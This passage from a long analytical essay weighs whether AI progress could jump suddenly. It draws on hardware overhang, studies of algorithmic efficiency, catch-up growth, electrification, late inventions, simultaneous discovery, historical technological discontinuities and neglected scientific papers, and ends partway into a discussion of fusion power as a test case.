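A hardware overhang would make the effects of such a discovery more sudden. Byrnes guesses that the brain-like AI he envisions could learn and run at human speed on something like one gaming graphics card. He thinks training it would take a thousandth of the computation developers used for language models in 2022. He expects that by the time someone invents it, there will be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies.

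If 215 million copies started doing research, they would outnumber today's human researchers by about 21.5 to 1, enough for a tenfold speed-up in MacAskill and Moorhouse's simple equation. The chips would already be in place, so whether this increase happened overnight would depend mainly on how fast the inventors could get access to them and copy the software.

Suppose instead that the same algorithm arrived when the world had only a hundred suitable chips, and that this number doubled every year. It would take about 21 years to reach 215 million, so the algorithm's effects would be spread over two decades.

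But having many chips can also make progress smoother. If the first version is as inefficient as Greenblatt expects, a company with 100,000 chips could still run 100 copies at a thousand chips each and would discover early that the approach worked, while a company with a hundred chips couldn't run even one copy. So more hardware makes a crude version practical sooner, as Christiano's argument requires.

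The size of the jump then depends on how much of the available hardware the first useful version needs. If it runs on one chip, its developers can scale it up almost immediately. If it needs the world's largest data centre, a further 300-fold increase in computation would take about six years at the 2.5-fold annual growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse reported, unless researchers made the algorithm more efficient. Byrnes's prediction of a sudden jump therefore depends heavily on his guess about the graphics card, and the cortex alone is not strong evidence for that guess.

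### Few large ideas or many small ones

Recent AI history offers some evidence about whether Hanson was right that progress comes in small pieces. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues found that better algorithms let developers in 2023 train a language model to a given level of performance with about 1/22,000 of the computation needed in 2012.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which inventions had made training more efficient. They took a small modern language model, put back older versions of its components and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the changes they tested each made training less than twice as efficient. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, but all the changes together made training only 7.9 times as efficient at this small scale. Improvements can overlap, so multiplying their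 separate gains can overstate total progress.

Two changes mattered much more in large models than in small ones. One was the Transformer, introduced in 2017, which compares the words in a text directly. It replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads words one at a time and keeps a memory of the earlier ones. The Transformer's advantage was about 8-fold at the lower end of the experiments and 29-fold at a higher level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was 77-fold with the computing power of 2017 and about 350-fold with that of 2023.

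The second change was a better rule for dividing computation between making a model larger and training it on more text. Developers adopted this rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, after 2022. The estimated gains by 2023 were:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 8.5 |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 times | 1.9 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 1.4 |
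| Total | about 3,360 times | 11.7 |

The two large changes account for 88% of the doublings. The total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure, and many small inventions might explain the difference. Even if they explained all of it, the two large changes would still account for about 72% of the doublings.

These numbers are uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by current standards. The 352-fold gain is therefore a long extrapolation, and a slightly different trend would change it a lot. The study also stops in 2023, so it leaves out later advances such as models that reason at length before answering.

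Others who have looked closely at language models see more small steps. Skarupke (2026), in *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better*, observes that a modern model has the same basic structure as the 2017 Transformer, but that almost every detail has changed. He attributes the progress to big and little improvements "in a hundred different directions". For example, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about one-eleventh as many chip-hours as that of Meta's Llama 3.1, on weaker chips, because of several separate improvements. But the most effective of those improvements also worked best at large scale.

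Some of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data, which also reduces the computation a model needs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term a misnomer for this reason. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes examines a program called nanochat, which matches the 2019 model GPT-2 but costs $73 to train instead of about $43,000. He guesses that better data contributed more to this 600-fold saving (8 times) than hardware (6 times), better learning algorithms (5 times) or engineering (2.5 times).

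Estimates of the overall speed of progress can't settle the question either, because even a reliable one wouldn't show whether one idea or many had produced it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), from the institute where Yudkowsky works, estimates how fast the computation needed to match an existing level of ability is falling. One method gave 60-fold a year and another gave 16-fold. The author expected about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that two or three models with unusually wasteful training drove the result. Matching an existing model also differs from advancing the frontier, since followers can learn from a leader's methods and outputs.

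#### A large idea with gradual effects

The Transformer supports Yudkowsky's belief that one idea can matter more than hundreds of others. But its effects arrived gradually, as Christiano would have predicted, because its advantage grew with the computing power used to run it.

The Transformer's effects would have been more sudden if nobody had thought of it until 2023, when developers already had the computing power for which Gundlach and colleagues estimate an advantage of about 350-fold. The first company to train a large one would have gained most of that advantage at once. Similar ideas could still be undiscovered, and Gundlach and colleagues give a reason why researchers might miss them. Such an idea can show little benefit in a small experiment, or even make a small model worse, so researchers may discard it before testing it at the scale where it works. This makes p lower than one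 would expect from the amount of money in the field.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats such ideas as weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to future progress. They could be part of an argument for or against an intelligence explosion, depending on one's other assumptions.

Byrnes uses the same history to argue for a sudden jump. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and well-chosen settings for it, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. He infers that once researchers have a good basic method, they soon get close to the best it can do. This is a form of the efficient-search claim, which Byrnes loosely associates with Christiano, but he thinks it supports a sudden jump because a new method that researchers perfect quickly would spend little time in a crude, half-useful state. He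 admits that he has no experience training language models and that analogies with them are not very strong evidence about a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet.

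## What history shows about unexploited possibilities

Christiano expects a cruder version to come first, and Byrnes replies that people overlooked ideas such as wheeled suitcases. Both claims are partly about history. Historians have studied many possibilities that went unused for years or centuries, sometimes because nobody had the idea and sometimes because whoever had it lacked money, materials, customers or trained workers.

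### Growth from borrowed techniques

Catch-up growth is the clearest case of rapid growth from ideas that already existed. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that a country that industrialises late can grow faster than the pioneers did, because it can buy or copy machines that they had to invent. A country that is further behind has more to copy. He estimated that Russian industry grew by about 8% a year in the 1890s.

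Three Asian countries later grew at similar rates across their whole economies. These figures come from the historical estimates of the economist Angus Maddison:

| Country | Period | Growth in income per person, per year | Doubling time | Income per person as a share of the US level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1950–1973 | 8.1% | 9 years | from 20% to 69% |
| South Korea | 1973–1990 | 6.8% | 10 years | from 17% to 38% |
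| China | 1978–2008 | 6.6% | 11 years | from 5% to 22% |

Total output grew faster than this because populations were growing too. In official statistics, growth in the best single years was about 13% in Japan and about 15% in South Korea and China. At 15% a year, output doubles in five years, but none of these countries kept that up for so long. Even these peaks were at most about half the 30% a year that *Explosive growth from AI automation* uses as the threshold for explosive growth.

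Low savings don't explain this ceiling. Japan invested roughly a third of its output in its fastest years, and China later invested more than 40%. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if an AI system able to replace an average worker cost about $15,000, an economy could pass the 30% threshold by saving a fifth of its output. The Asian economies saved more than that but grew much more slowly, partly because their new factories needed workers.

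Alwyn Young's *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995) shows how much East Asia's fast-growing economies relied on adding workers and machines. Outside agriculture, South Korean output grew by about 10% a year between 1966 and 1990, but total factor productivity grew by only 1.7% a year. The rest came from more machines, more schooling and more people in paid work. Growth from moving farmers into factories ends once they have moved. The 1.7% probably understates how much South Korea gained from foreign techniques, since these often arrive built into imported machines. Young's figures fit Binder's view that a supply of manufactured workers would remove a major limit on growth.

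The other limit is that a country eventually runs out of things to copy. A simple way to describe this is

Growth = growth of the leader + c × ln(leader's income / own income)

where c measures how quickly the country closes the gap. Suppose the leader grows by 2% a year and c is 3%. A country with an eighth of the leader's income would grow by about 8%, but by the time it had half the leader's income, it would grow by only about 4%. The leader itself has nobody to copy. Catch-up growth can therefore make a poor country grow very fast, but it can't do the same for the richest one.

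Many countries had plenty to copy and still didn't catch up. Moses Abramovitz, in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986), compared output per hour in 15 industrial countries with that in the United States. These countries fell further behind between 1870 and 1950. Their average then rose from under half the American level in 1950 to about three-quarters in 1979. Abramovitz thought a country also needed what he called social capability, which includes education, sound institutions and experience of running large companies. American methods also suited huge markets and cheap raw materials, which most of Europe didn't have.

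Brad De Long pointed out in 1988 that studies of this kind can exaggerate how often countries catch up. He was criticising a paper by William Baumol that looked at countries that had become rich, so any that started poor must have grown quickly. De Long added countries that had looked promising in 1870, such as Argentina and Portugal, and found little tendency for the poorer countries to catch up.

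So even a visible possibility can go unused for a century, because using an idea can be much harder than finding it.

### A stockpile from the 1930s

Alexander Field thinks the leading economy can also build up a stock of unused techniques. In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003), he estimates that American total factor productivity grew by 2.3% a year between 1929 and 1941, faster than in the 1920s (2.0%) or the boom from 1948 to 1973 (1.9%). Over twelve years, that growth compounds to 31%, so the United States produced nearly a third more from roughly the same labour and equipment.

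This happened during the Great Depression. Field points to new highways that made trucking more efficient and to industrial laboratories, which employed more than four times as many scientists and engineers in 1940 as in 1927. He argues that this work laid much of the foundation for the post-war boom. On this account, weak demand delayed the use of known techniques for about a decade, and the economy grew quickly once people could afford the products.

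The numbers support only part of this account. Productivity statistics measure techniques that companies already use, so a gain recorded by 1941 doesn't show how many inventions were still unused. Field's productivity growth rate for the 1930s is also only slightly above his rate for the 1920s, a difference that adds up to about 3.5% over twelve years.

The claim that productivity grew faster in the 1930s than in any other decade of the century may be wrong. In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019) revised the figures for 1899 to 1941, using better data on workers' skills and covering more industries. They found slower growth than earlier studies had and rejected the claim. The decade was probably inventive, but it is weak evidence for an exceptional stockpile of unexploited ideas.

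### Forty years to rearrange a factory

Electric power is a better-documented case of a known technique that took decades to produce large benefits. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Paul David reports that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. Their share passed half only around 1920, and the large gain in manufacturing productivity came in the decade after that.

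A typical factory in 1890 had one steam engine, which turned long iron shafts under the ceiling. Belts ran from the shafts to the machines. When owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts, so the factory worked much as before.

The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of lining them up under a shaft. They could also use lighter, single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the others. But this required a new layout and often a new building, even though the old factory still made money. Electricity also had to become cheaper, and engineers had to learn how to design the new plants.

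The lifespan of a building can account for delays of this length. If factories last 40 years and owners change the layout only when they rebuild, one factory in forty converts each year, and half have converted after 20 years. In David's account, fast-growing industries that were building new plants anyway switched first. The delay would therefore matter less in an economy like Binder's, where most factories would be new, than in one where existing companies fit AI into their current offices and plants.

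The economist Bryan Caplan uses the example of electricity to argue that AI's effects will be modest and gradual. He doubts that any one technology will raise growth by even one percentage point a year. A Planned Obsolescence post that quotes him agrees that a new technology usually brings a one-off gain, but notes that world growth rose from under 0.1% a year in the distant past to about 1% around 1800 and about 3% in recent decades. The post attributes this acceleration to a continual effort to innovate, which by its guess is a thousand times larger than it was 2,000 years ago. If that's right, electricity is a good guide to how companies will adopt AI but a poor guide to what a much larger research workforce could do.

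### Inventions that seem late

Electric motors were known for decades before they were exploited, but it is less clear what was missing for other inventions. In Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2010), the economist Alex Tabarrok contrasts ideas that came too early, such as Leonardo da Vinci's helicopter, with ideas that people could have had much sooner, such as the randomised trial, in which chance decides who receives a treatment. He imagines Aristotle or one of his students proposing such trials and changing the world.

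Tabarrok also suggests a reason such ideas stay hidden. Someone who proposes one has to answer the question "if this is so great why hasn't it been done before?", which doesn't arise for an idea that has only just become possible. So belief in the efficient-search claim could discourage people from searching.

Jason Crawford, who collects examples of inventions that seem to have come late in The Roots of Progress' *Why did it take so long*, thinks one has to check every part, material and manufacturing process before calling an invention late, because a minor detail can decide whether a machine is practical. Even the first bicycle prototype, which was mostly wood, apparently had brass bearings to reduce friction, so a medieval carpenter would have needed more than the skill to make two wheels, a frame and a seat. Later versions needed good metal parts at a reasonable price. Crawford also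 thinks the bicycle may have needed people with the leisure to ride it. The state of the roads would also have mattered to riders on hard tyres.

The flying shuttle is a much better candidate. Weavers passed the shuttle, which carries the thread across the loom, from hand to hand until 1733, when John Kay found a way to jerk it across with a string. Anton Howes says in *Is Innovation in Human Nature?* that Kay added only "some wood and some string" and needed no special skill or science. Howes quotes a later inventor, Bennet Woodcroft, who remarked that millions of skilled people had woven for over 5,000 years without speeding up the operation.

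But Crawford's test applies to the loom as well. Kay fitted his device to a horizontal loom worked by treadles, which Europeans took up only around the eleventh century, so the relevant delay is about 700 years rather than 5,000. If the yearly chance of discovery had been 0.1%, the chance of missing the idea for 5,000 years would have been 0.7% (0.999^5000), but the chance of missing it for 700 years would have been 50%. So the idea may have been hard, but not almost impossible, to find.

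Kay's experience also gives a reason nobody was looking. According to Howes, the shuttle was technically illegal because it saved labour. Competitors copied it despite Kay's patent, and he eventually moved to France. The efficient-search claim depends on people profiting from what they find, but Kay hardly did. In a passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, Howes concludes more broadly that people often fail to innovate because it never occurs to them to try, and that they pick up the habit of improving things from other people.

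The wheeled suitcase, which Byrnes uses as an example, shows a different problem, because the idea existed for decades but few people bought one. Bernard Sadow received an American patent for one in 1972, after the first Moon landing, but Matt Ridley's *How Innovation Works* (2020) lists earlier patents for luggage on wheels, starting in the 1920s. Porters carried bags at many stations, and wheels were little use on stairs or rough ground, which may explain some of the low demand. Crawford lists wheeled luggage among the cases that still need a convincing explanation.

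Anesthesia is a stronger example. In 1800, the chemist Humphry Davy suggested in print that surgeons might use nitrous oxide because it seemed to dull pain. Chemists had known about ether for even longer. Yet surgeons kept operating on conscious patients until a public demonstration of ether in Boston in October 1846. Two months later, a surgeon in London amputated a leg under ether. Patients would surely have paid for painless surgery earlier, and the materials were available. This is good evidence that people can overlook something very valuable for decades, at least when few of them run experiments.

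#### A more systematic check

People who collect examples of late inventions tend to remember the striking ones. The engineering writer Brian Potter tried to avoid this by using the AI model Claude to analyse when each of a wide range of inventions first became feasible. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) summarises the result as mostly reassuring, since people invented most useful technologies fairly soon after they became possible.

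The aeroplane is a typical case. It needed an engine that was powerful for its weight, and such engines appeared around 1880, so the earliest plausible date for powered flight was the late 1880s. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, about 15 years later. By the same test, general anaesthesia, the stethoscope and reinforced concrete came very late, and canning and the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns automatically, came quite late.

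Potter's check covers many more cases than anyone's list of favourite examples, and he published the prompts and answers. But Claude had to judge what people could have built in a world that never existed, and nobody can test those answers directly. Potter also started from inventions that people eventually made.

### Ideas that several people found

Simultaneous discovery is the main evidence that people usually find ideas soon after they become possible. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). Familiar examples include calculus, the telephone and the theory of evolution. An idea that two people found at almost the same time is unlikely to have gone undiscovered for another century without them.

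The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He had studied 264 discoveries that more than one person made independently, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 34 had four or more. He argued that even discoveries with one known author would often have been made by other scientists too, if they hadn't dropped their projects when somebody else published first.

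The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed how little this reveals about what people missed. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he imagined 1,000 blindfolded men who each pick at random from a tree with 1,000 apples. The expected share of apples that exactly k men reach for is

e^(−1) / k!

where k! means k × (k − 1) × ... × 1. The results match Merton's counts surprisingly well:

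| Men who reach for the same apple | Expected number of apples | Merton's discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

In this model, 368 of the 1,000 apples stay on the tree, even though hundreds of men choose an apple that someone else has also chosen. So multiple discoveries can be common while more than a third of available ideas remain undiscovered.

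The true number of unfound ideas could be far higher. Merton found 11 discoveries that six or more people had made independently, while Price's model predicts about one, so some ideas were probably much easier to find than others. If the tree had another 1,000 apples hidden behind leaves, each with only a 1% chance that anyone would reach for it, the men would pick about ten of them, and two men would almost never reach for the same one. Merton's list would look the same, but about 1,360 apples would be left on the tree instead of 368. Multiple discoveries show which ideas were easy to find, so we can't use them to count the ideas that nobody found.

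A hundred times as many men would find far more of the hidden apples, about 630 of the thousand, because each apple would attract one man on average. Price's model therefore fits MacAskill and Moorhouse's case for a vast research workforce, provided that the searchers choose independently.

An idea can also come late and then be discovered by several people independently. Cowen (2026), in *The Marginal Revolution*, asks why economists took so long to analyse choices in terms of small changes, such as the value of one more loaf of bread. The idea spread in the 1870s through the separate work of William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras. Three discoveries within a few years suggest that the idea was easy to find by 1870, but it may have been harder to find in 1800.

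### Sudden jumps in technology

If people often overlooked large possibilities, one might expect technology to jump forward when somebody noticed them. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated 2020) looked for such jumps. Its researchers collected about ninety suggestions, many from personal contacts and from questions they had posted online (AI Impacts, 2019), and studied 38 trends in detail.

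The researchers measured each jump by how many years of progress it was ahead of the earlier trend. Suppose a record had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If it is now 800, it has gained 200 units, or 100 years of progress, in 5 years, which counts as a 95-year jump. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the break to stand out.

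They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, which came from 63 separate events. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, discusses their likely causes:

| Event | What jumped | Size of the jump, in years of earlier progress | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a century of ever taller pyramids |
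| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Earlier messages went by ship |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The first cable had failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away |
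| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft could at last fly far enough |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 | New theory of bridge design and a busy crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | New physics and massive spending |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 | Rockets could at last fly far enough |
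| A new superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | Unexpected class of materials |

A jump in performance doesn't always mean that an opportunity had gone unused. The first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners in 1909, but it couldn't cross an ocean. Aircraft gradually gained speed and range, and by the time they could cross the Atlantic in 1919, they were about four times as fast as ships. The record for crossing speed therefore jumped, although no single invention had been missing until then.

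In a few of the ten cases, people could probably have acted sooner, but the possibilities went unused because they weren't worth much. Grace suggests that a gun like the Paris Gun had been feasible for some time but wasn't worth building. The Paris Gun carried a small payload and could hit only something as large as a city. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its cargo holds.

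The second telegraph cable is a better example of a neglected opportunity. The first had worked for about a month in 1858, and people had celebrated it in the streets. It still took eight years to lay a lasting replacement, mostly because too few people would support the project. Grace thinks the persistence of one businessman, Cyrus Field, may have brought it forward by years. People already knew the idea could work, so the project mainly lacked money and determination.

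#### How common the jumps were

Large, robust jumps occurred about once per thousand years in the average trend. Someone following 38 such trends would expect one roughly every 26 years. About 14% of all progress in these trends came from such jumps.

These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. It treats its results as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from 50 technologies instead and finds 12 with big jumps. If a third of those held up under closer study, that would leave four, or 8%, and even that may be too many. By comparison, 32% of the trends in AI Impacts' sample had a large, robust jump. A trend and a technology aren't the same unit, but much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose their cases.

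The size of a jump also depends on how one extends the old trend. Measured against steady exponential growth, the *Great Eastern* was 400 years early. But naval ships had been growing faster and faster, and if the trend includes that acceleration, it was only 11 to 13 years early.

An invention can matter a great deal and still produce no clear jump in a steady trend, as several famous examples show. Deaths from syphilis were already falling steeply when penicillin arrived, though penicillin was far less unpleasant than the previous treatment. American cotton production grew about as fast before Eli Whitney's cotton gin as after it. Progress in chess programs and particle accelerators was also smooth.

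Jumps were most common in features that weren't the main point of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 such trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the smaller and less certain ones, compared with 0.7 in the other 22. This mildly supports Christiano's view that progress is smoother where more people are trying to improve what is being measured, though Grace lists that as a question still to test.

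Grace also found that the rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the trends, and that in 14 of those, a sharp change coincided with a jump. A jump may therefore be the start of a faster period rather than a single gain, which could support Byrnes's argument. Grace made this observation quickly and says somebody should check it before relying on it.

### Papers that slept for decades

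Scientific papers provide a much larger sample than inventions do. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) searched 22 million papers from more than a century for "sleeping beauties", papers that other scientists ignored for years and then suddenly began to cite.

They gave each paper a score, B, that compares its yearly citations with a straight line from its first year to its best year:

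B = sum, over all years up to the best one, of (line − citations) / max(1, citations)

Suppose nobody cites a paper for 50 years, and then it receives 100 citations in one year. The line rises by 2 citations a year, so the gaps are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 98, and B is 2,450. If the paper had instead received 10 citations a year from its second year until the spike, B would be only 196. The score is therefore higher for papers with a long sleep and a strong awakening, and calculating it doesn't require setting a minimum length for the sleep.

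Ke and colleagues found that sleeping beauties fall on a continuous range, from papers that scientists noticed slightly late to papers that they ignored for a lifetime. Earlier studies had treated them as rare exceptions. The 15 highest-scoring papers went largely unnoticed for between 46 and 101 years, with a median of 67. They include Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data, which drew little attention until 2002, and the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete.

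Extreme cases are still unusual. Most papers had low scores, and the thousand highest-scoring ones make up about one in 22,000 of the total. But even one rediscovered paper can matter if it starts a new field.

A paper can score high because its result became useful only later, so the high scores don't mean that scientists had overlooked thousands of useful results. The second-ranked paper is a 1958 recipe for making graphite oxide. It became popular in the 2000s, after physicists isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick that chemists can make from graphite oxide. Nobody could have used the recipe for graphene research in the 1960s, because there was none. Pearson's method is likewise much more useful to someone with a computer.

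Thirteen of the top 15 papers began to be cited heavily between 1994 and 2007. This suggests common causes, such as the growth of nanotechnology and online searching, rather than 13 separate oversights. A lack of citations doesn't prove that scientists had forgotten a result, since they often use a textbook formula without citing the original paper.

Researchers in a different field were usually the ones who began citing a long-neglected paper. Among the thousand highest-scoring papers, about 80% received at least three-quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. Specialists were apparently fairly good at finding what they needed in their own literature, but much worse at noticing what would be useful to others.

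Some sleeping papers may contain unused inventions. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, Van Raan (2015) looked for work with practical applications among sleeping papers in physics, chemistry and engineering. According to a follow-up, *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019), more than half of the sleeping papers were about applications. Van Raan's earlier work had found that the chance of a deeply neglected paper waking falls rapidly the longer it sleeps. This could mean most old neglected papers contain little of value, or that hardly anyone looks at them.

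Ke and colleagues also had to leave out every paper that had never been cited, because the delay before a paper is recognized can't be measured until someone recognizes it. This removed 12.8 million of the 35.2 million papers in their main database, or 36%. Most of these papers are probably unimportant, but if there are valuable results that everybody has missed, many of them would be in this group.

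### Frequency, size and speed

Lists of past inventions make the delay between an invention becoming possible and someone making it look shorter than it is, because they leave out inventions nobody has made yet. Suppose ten inventions become possible every year, and people find nine of them within five years but take 200 years to find the tenth. A historian in 2026 who studied inventions that had become possible since 1900 would see more than a thousand quick discoveries and no slow ones. She would conclude that people find every invention within five years, even though a tenth of them were still missing.

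The record therefore supports the efficient-search claim for ideas that several people could easily have found. It can't reliably show how often large ideas went unnoticed. Anaesthesia shows that this has happened, and Potter's results suggest that such cases are a minority among the inventions people did make.

Differences in size are easier to see. Poor countries have had room to raise income per person five- to twentyfold with known techniques, and these gains extended across whole economies. Most late inventions and sudden jumps affected only one product or one measurement. Explosive power, for example, once jumped by the equivalent of 7,000 years of earlier progress, without a comparable jump in economic output. No case in this record shows one overlooked idea doubling a rich country's output within a few years.

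In all three cases the main idea was already known, and how fast it was put to use depended mostly on what else had to change. Ether needed a bottle, a sponge and a willing surgeon, and its use spread across the Atlantic in two months. Electric motors needed new factories and took about forty years. Japan needed new factories, more skilled workers and a generation of very high investment to raise its income per person from a fifth of the American level to two-thirds.

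## Fusion power as a test case

Fusion power has already been in development for longer than factories took to adapt to electric motors. By the middle of the twentieth century, physicists understood that light atomic nuclei release energy when they join together, as they do in the Sun. Scientists have spent about 70 years trying to build a power station on this principle. Yet no fusion experiment has produced more electricity than it used, as the Romanian news channel Antena 3 reported in 2026, citing the Financial Times.

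Governments have known for decades that fusion could supply almost unlimited energy without carbon emissions, so it is an unexploited possibility rather than an undiscovered idea. If a vast AI workforce can turn such possibilities into working machines within a few years, fusion should be an early example. The scenario *AI 2027* includes fusion power among the changes of 2029 in the more hopeful of its two endings.

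### Gain in the fuel and gain for the plant

Most fusion projects use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide very fast. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fusion Power*, the fuel has to be extremely hot, dense enough, and confined for long enough. Physicists multiply the three requirements together:

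Triple product = density × temperature × confinement time

Confinement time is the heat in the fuel divided by the rate at which heat escapes. For deuterium and tritium to stay hot without outside heating, the triple product has to reach about 3 × 10^21, with density in particles per cubic metre, temperature in units of 11.6 million °C and time in seconds.

A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold a plasma, a gas so hot that the electrons have separated from the nuclei. The plasma might contain 10^20 particles per cubic metre, about 250,000 times fewer than air, at a temperature of about 170 million °C (15 keV). At that density and temperature, it would have to keep its heat for two seconds. Laser fusion compresses a tiny capsule of fuel so hard that the fuel only has to keep its heat for much less than a billionth of a second.

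The usual measure of success is the energy gain:

Q = fusion energy released / energy used to heat the fuel

When deuterium and tritium fuse, a neutron carries off four-fifths of the energy and a helium nucleus carries the rest. In a tokamak, the neutron escapes but the helium stays and heats the plasma. At a Q of 5, the helium therefore heats the plasma as much as the outside equipment does, and at a Q of 10, twice as much.

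Q covers only the fuel, not the electricity that runs the equipment. The difference is enormous at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California. OKDIARIO's *California fires the world's largest energy laser at a target* gives NIF's record as 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy, a gain of 4.1, on 7 April 2025. A Russian news report, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза*, still gave this shot as the record in November 2026.

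For a similar shot in 2022, the laser system used about 422 megajoules of electricity, according to Antena 3. If the record shot used the same amount, its energy accounts look like this:

| Stage | Energy (megajoules) |
|---|---|
| Electricity for the lasers | about 422 |
| Laser energy delivered to the target | 2.08 |
| Fusion energy released | 8.6 |
| Electricity from that energy, at 40% efficiency | 3.4 |

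The fuel returned four times the energy that reached the target, but a power station built this way would generate less than 1% of the electricity it used. To break even with the same lasers, each shot would have to release about 120 times as much fusion energy. More efficient lasers would make this much easier. NIF's lasers turn about 0.5% of their electricity into energy on the target. At 10%, the station would break even if the fuel returned 25 times the energy that reached the target.

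A laser power station would also need 5 to 20 pulses per second, whereas NIF had achieved ignition only ten times by October 2025, almost three years after its first success. But NIF is also a weapons laboratory that helps the United States maintain its nuclear arsenal without full-scale tests, so its low efficiency is a poor guide to what a purpose-built plant could achieve.

### Why it has taken so long

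Plasma is hard to predict and confine. In *Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes*, an essay published by Google DeepMind, Griffin, Wallace and Brown (2026) describe much of its physics as poorly understood. Turbulence affects how well a fusion machine confines the plasma, and sudden failures called disruptions often end experiments and damage equipment. The machines are so expensive that most researchers run their experiments at about ten leading facilities.

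Griffin and colleagues also think progress has been fairly steady over the 70 years. In most fields, they argue, this much progress would have solved the main problems decades ago, but fusion's primary product arrives only at the end. In Christiano's picture of AI, by contrast, companies build cruder versions first because customers will pay for them. A fusion plant that returns 90% of the electricity it uses is worth no more to a customer than one that returns 10%, so fusion companies can't pay for each step with sales from the previous one.

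The neutrons also damage the structure around the plasma and make it radioactive, which limits how much maintenance people can do. Mohamed Abdou, an emeritus professor of engineering at UCLA, warns in Antena 3's report that if a part failed inside the chamber, operators would have to shut down the whole reactor. No machine has yet run continuously under the heat and radiation that a power station would produce.

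Tritium is also scarce. Sven Linow, a German professor and fusion sceptic, estimates in Antena 3's *Miliarde de euro pentru fuziunea nucleară* that the world has about 50 kilograms. Half of any stock decays in 12.3 years. A single plant that produced a gigawatt of fusion power for a year would burn about 56 kilograms, more than Linow's estimate of the world's supply.

Power stations would therefore have to make their own tritium by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which neutrons can turn into tritium. Linow says nobody has successfully tested this, even in a laboratory. Ulrich Sigel, vice-president of the laser fusion company Focused Energy, accepts that questions remain but regards them as an engineering task. He may be right, since the nuclear reactions are well understood, but a plant would still have to catch nearly every neutron, recover the tritium and survive the radiation at the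 same time.

Money and construction time have held fusion back too. ITER, an international tokamak in the south of France, is the most expensive example. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that the project began in 2006 and was due to be finished in 2016 for $6 billion. Full operation is now due in 2039. Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear*, which draws on The Economist, cites a US congressional estimate that costs have risen from $18 billion to $32.4 billion in 2023 dollars.

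Much of ITER's delay has little to do with physics. Each member wanted to make critical components, so Russia, the European Union, the United States, Japan, China and South Korea share the work on the magnets. An AI system that understood plasma perfectly would still have had to wait for the parts.

### A new superconductor and a smaller machine

Stronger magnets can make a tokamak much smaller. The pressure a plasma can have depends on the pressure of the magnetic field around it, which rises with the square of the field. At the temperatures that reactors use, fusion power per cubic metre rises roughly with the square of the plasma's pressure. Putting these together gives

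Power density ∝ (plasma pressure / magnetic pressure)² × (magnetic field)⁴

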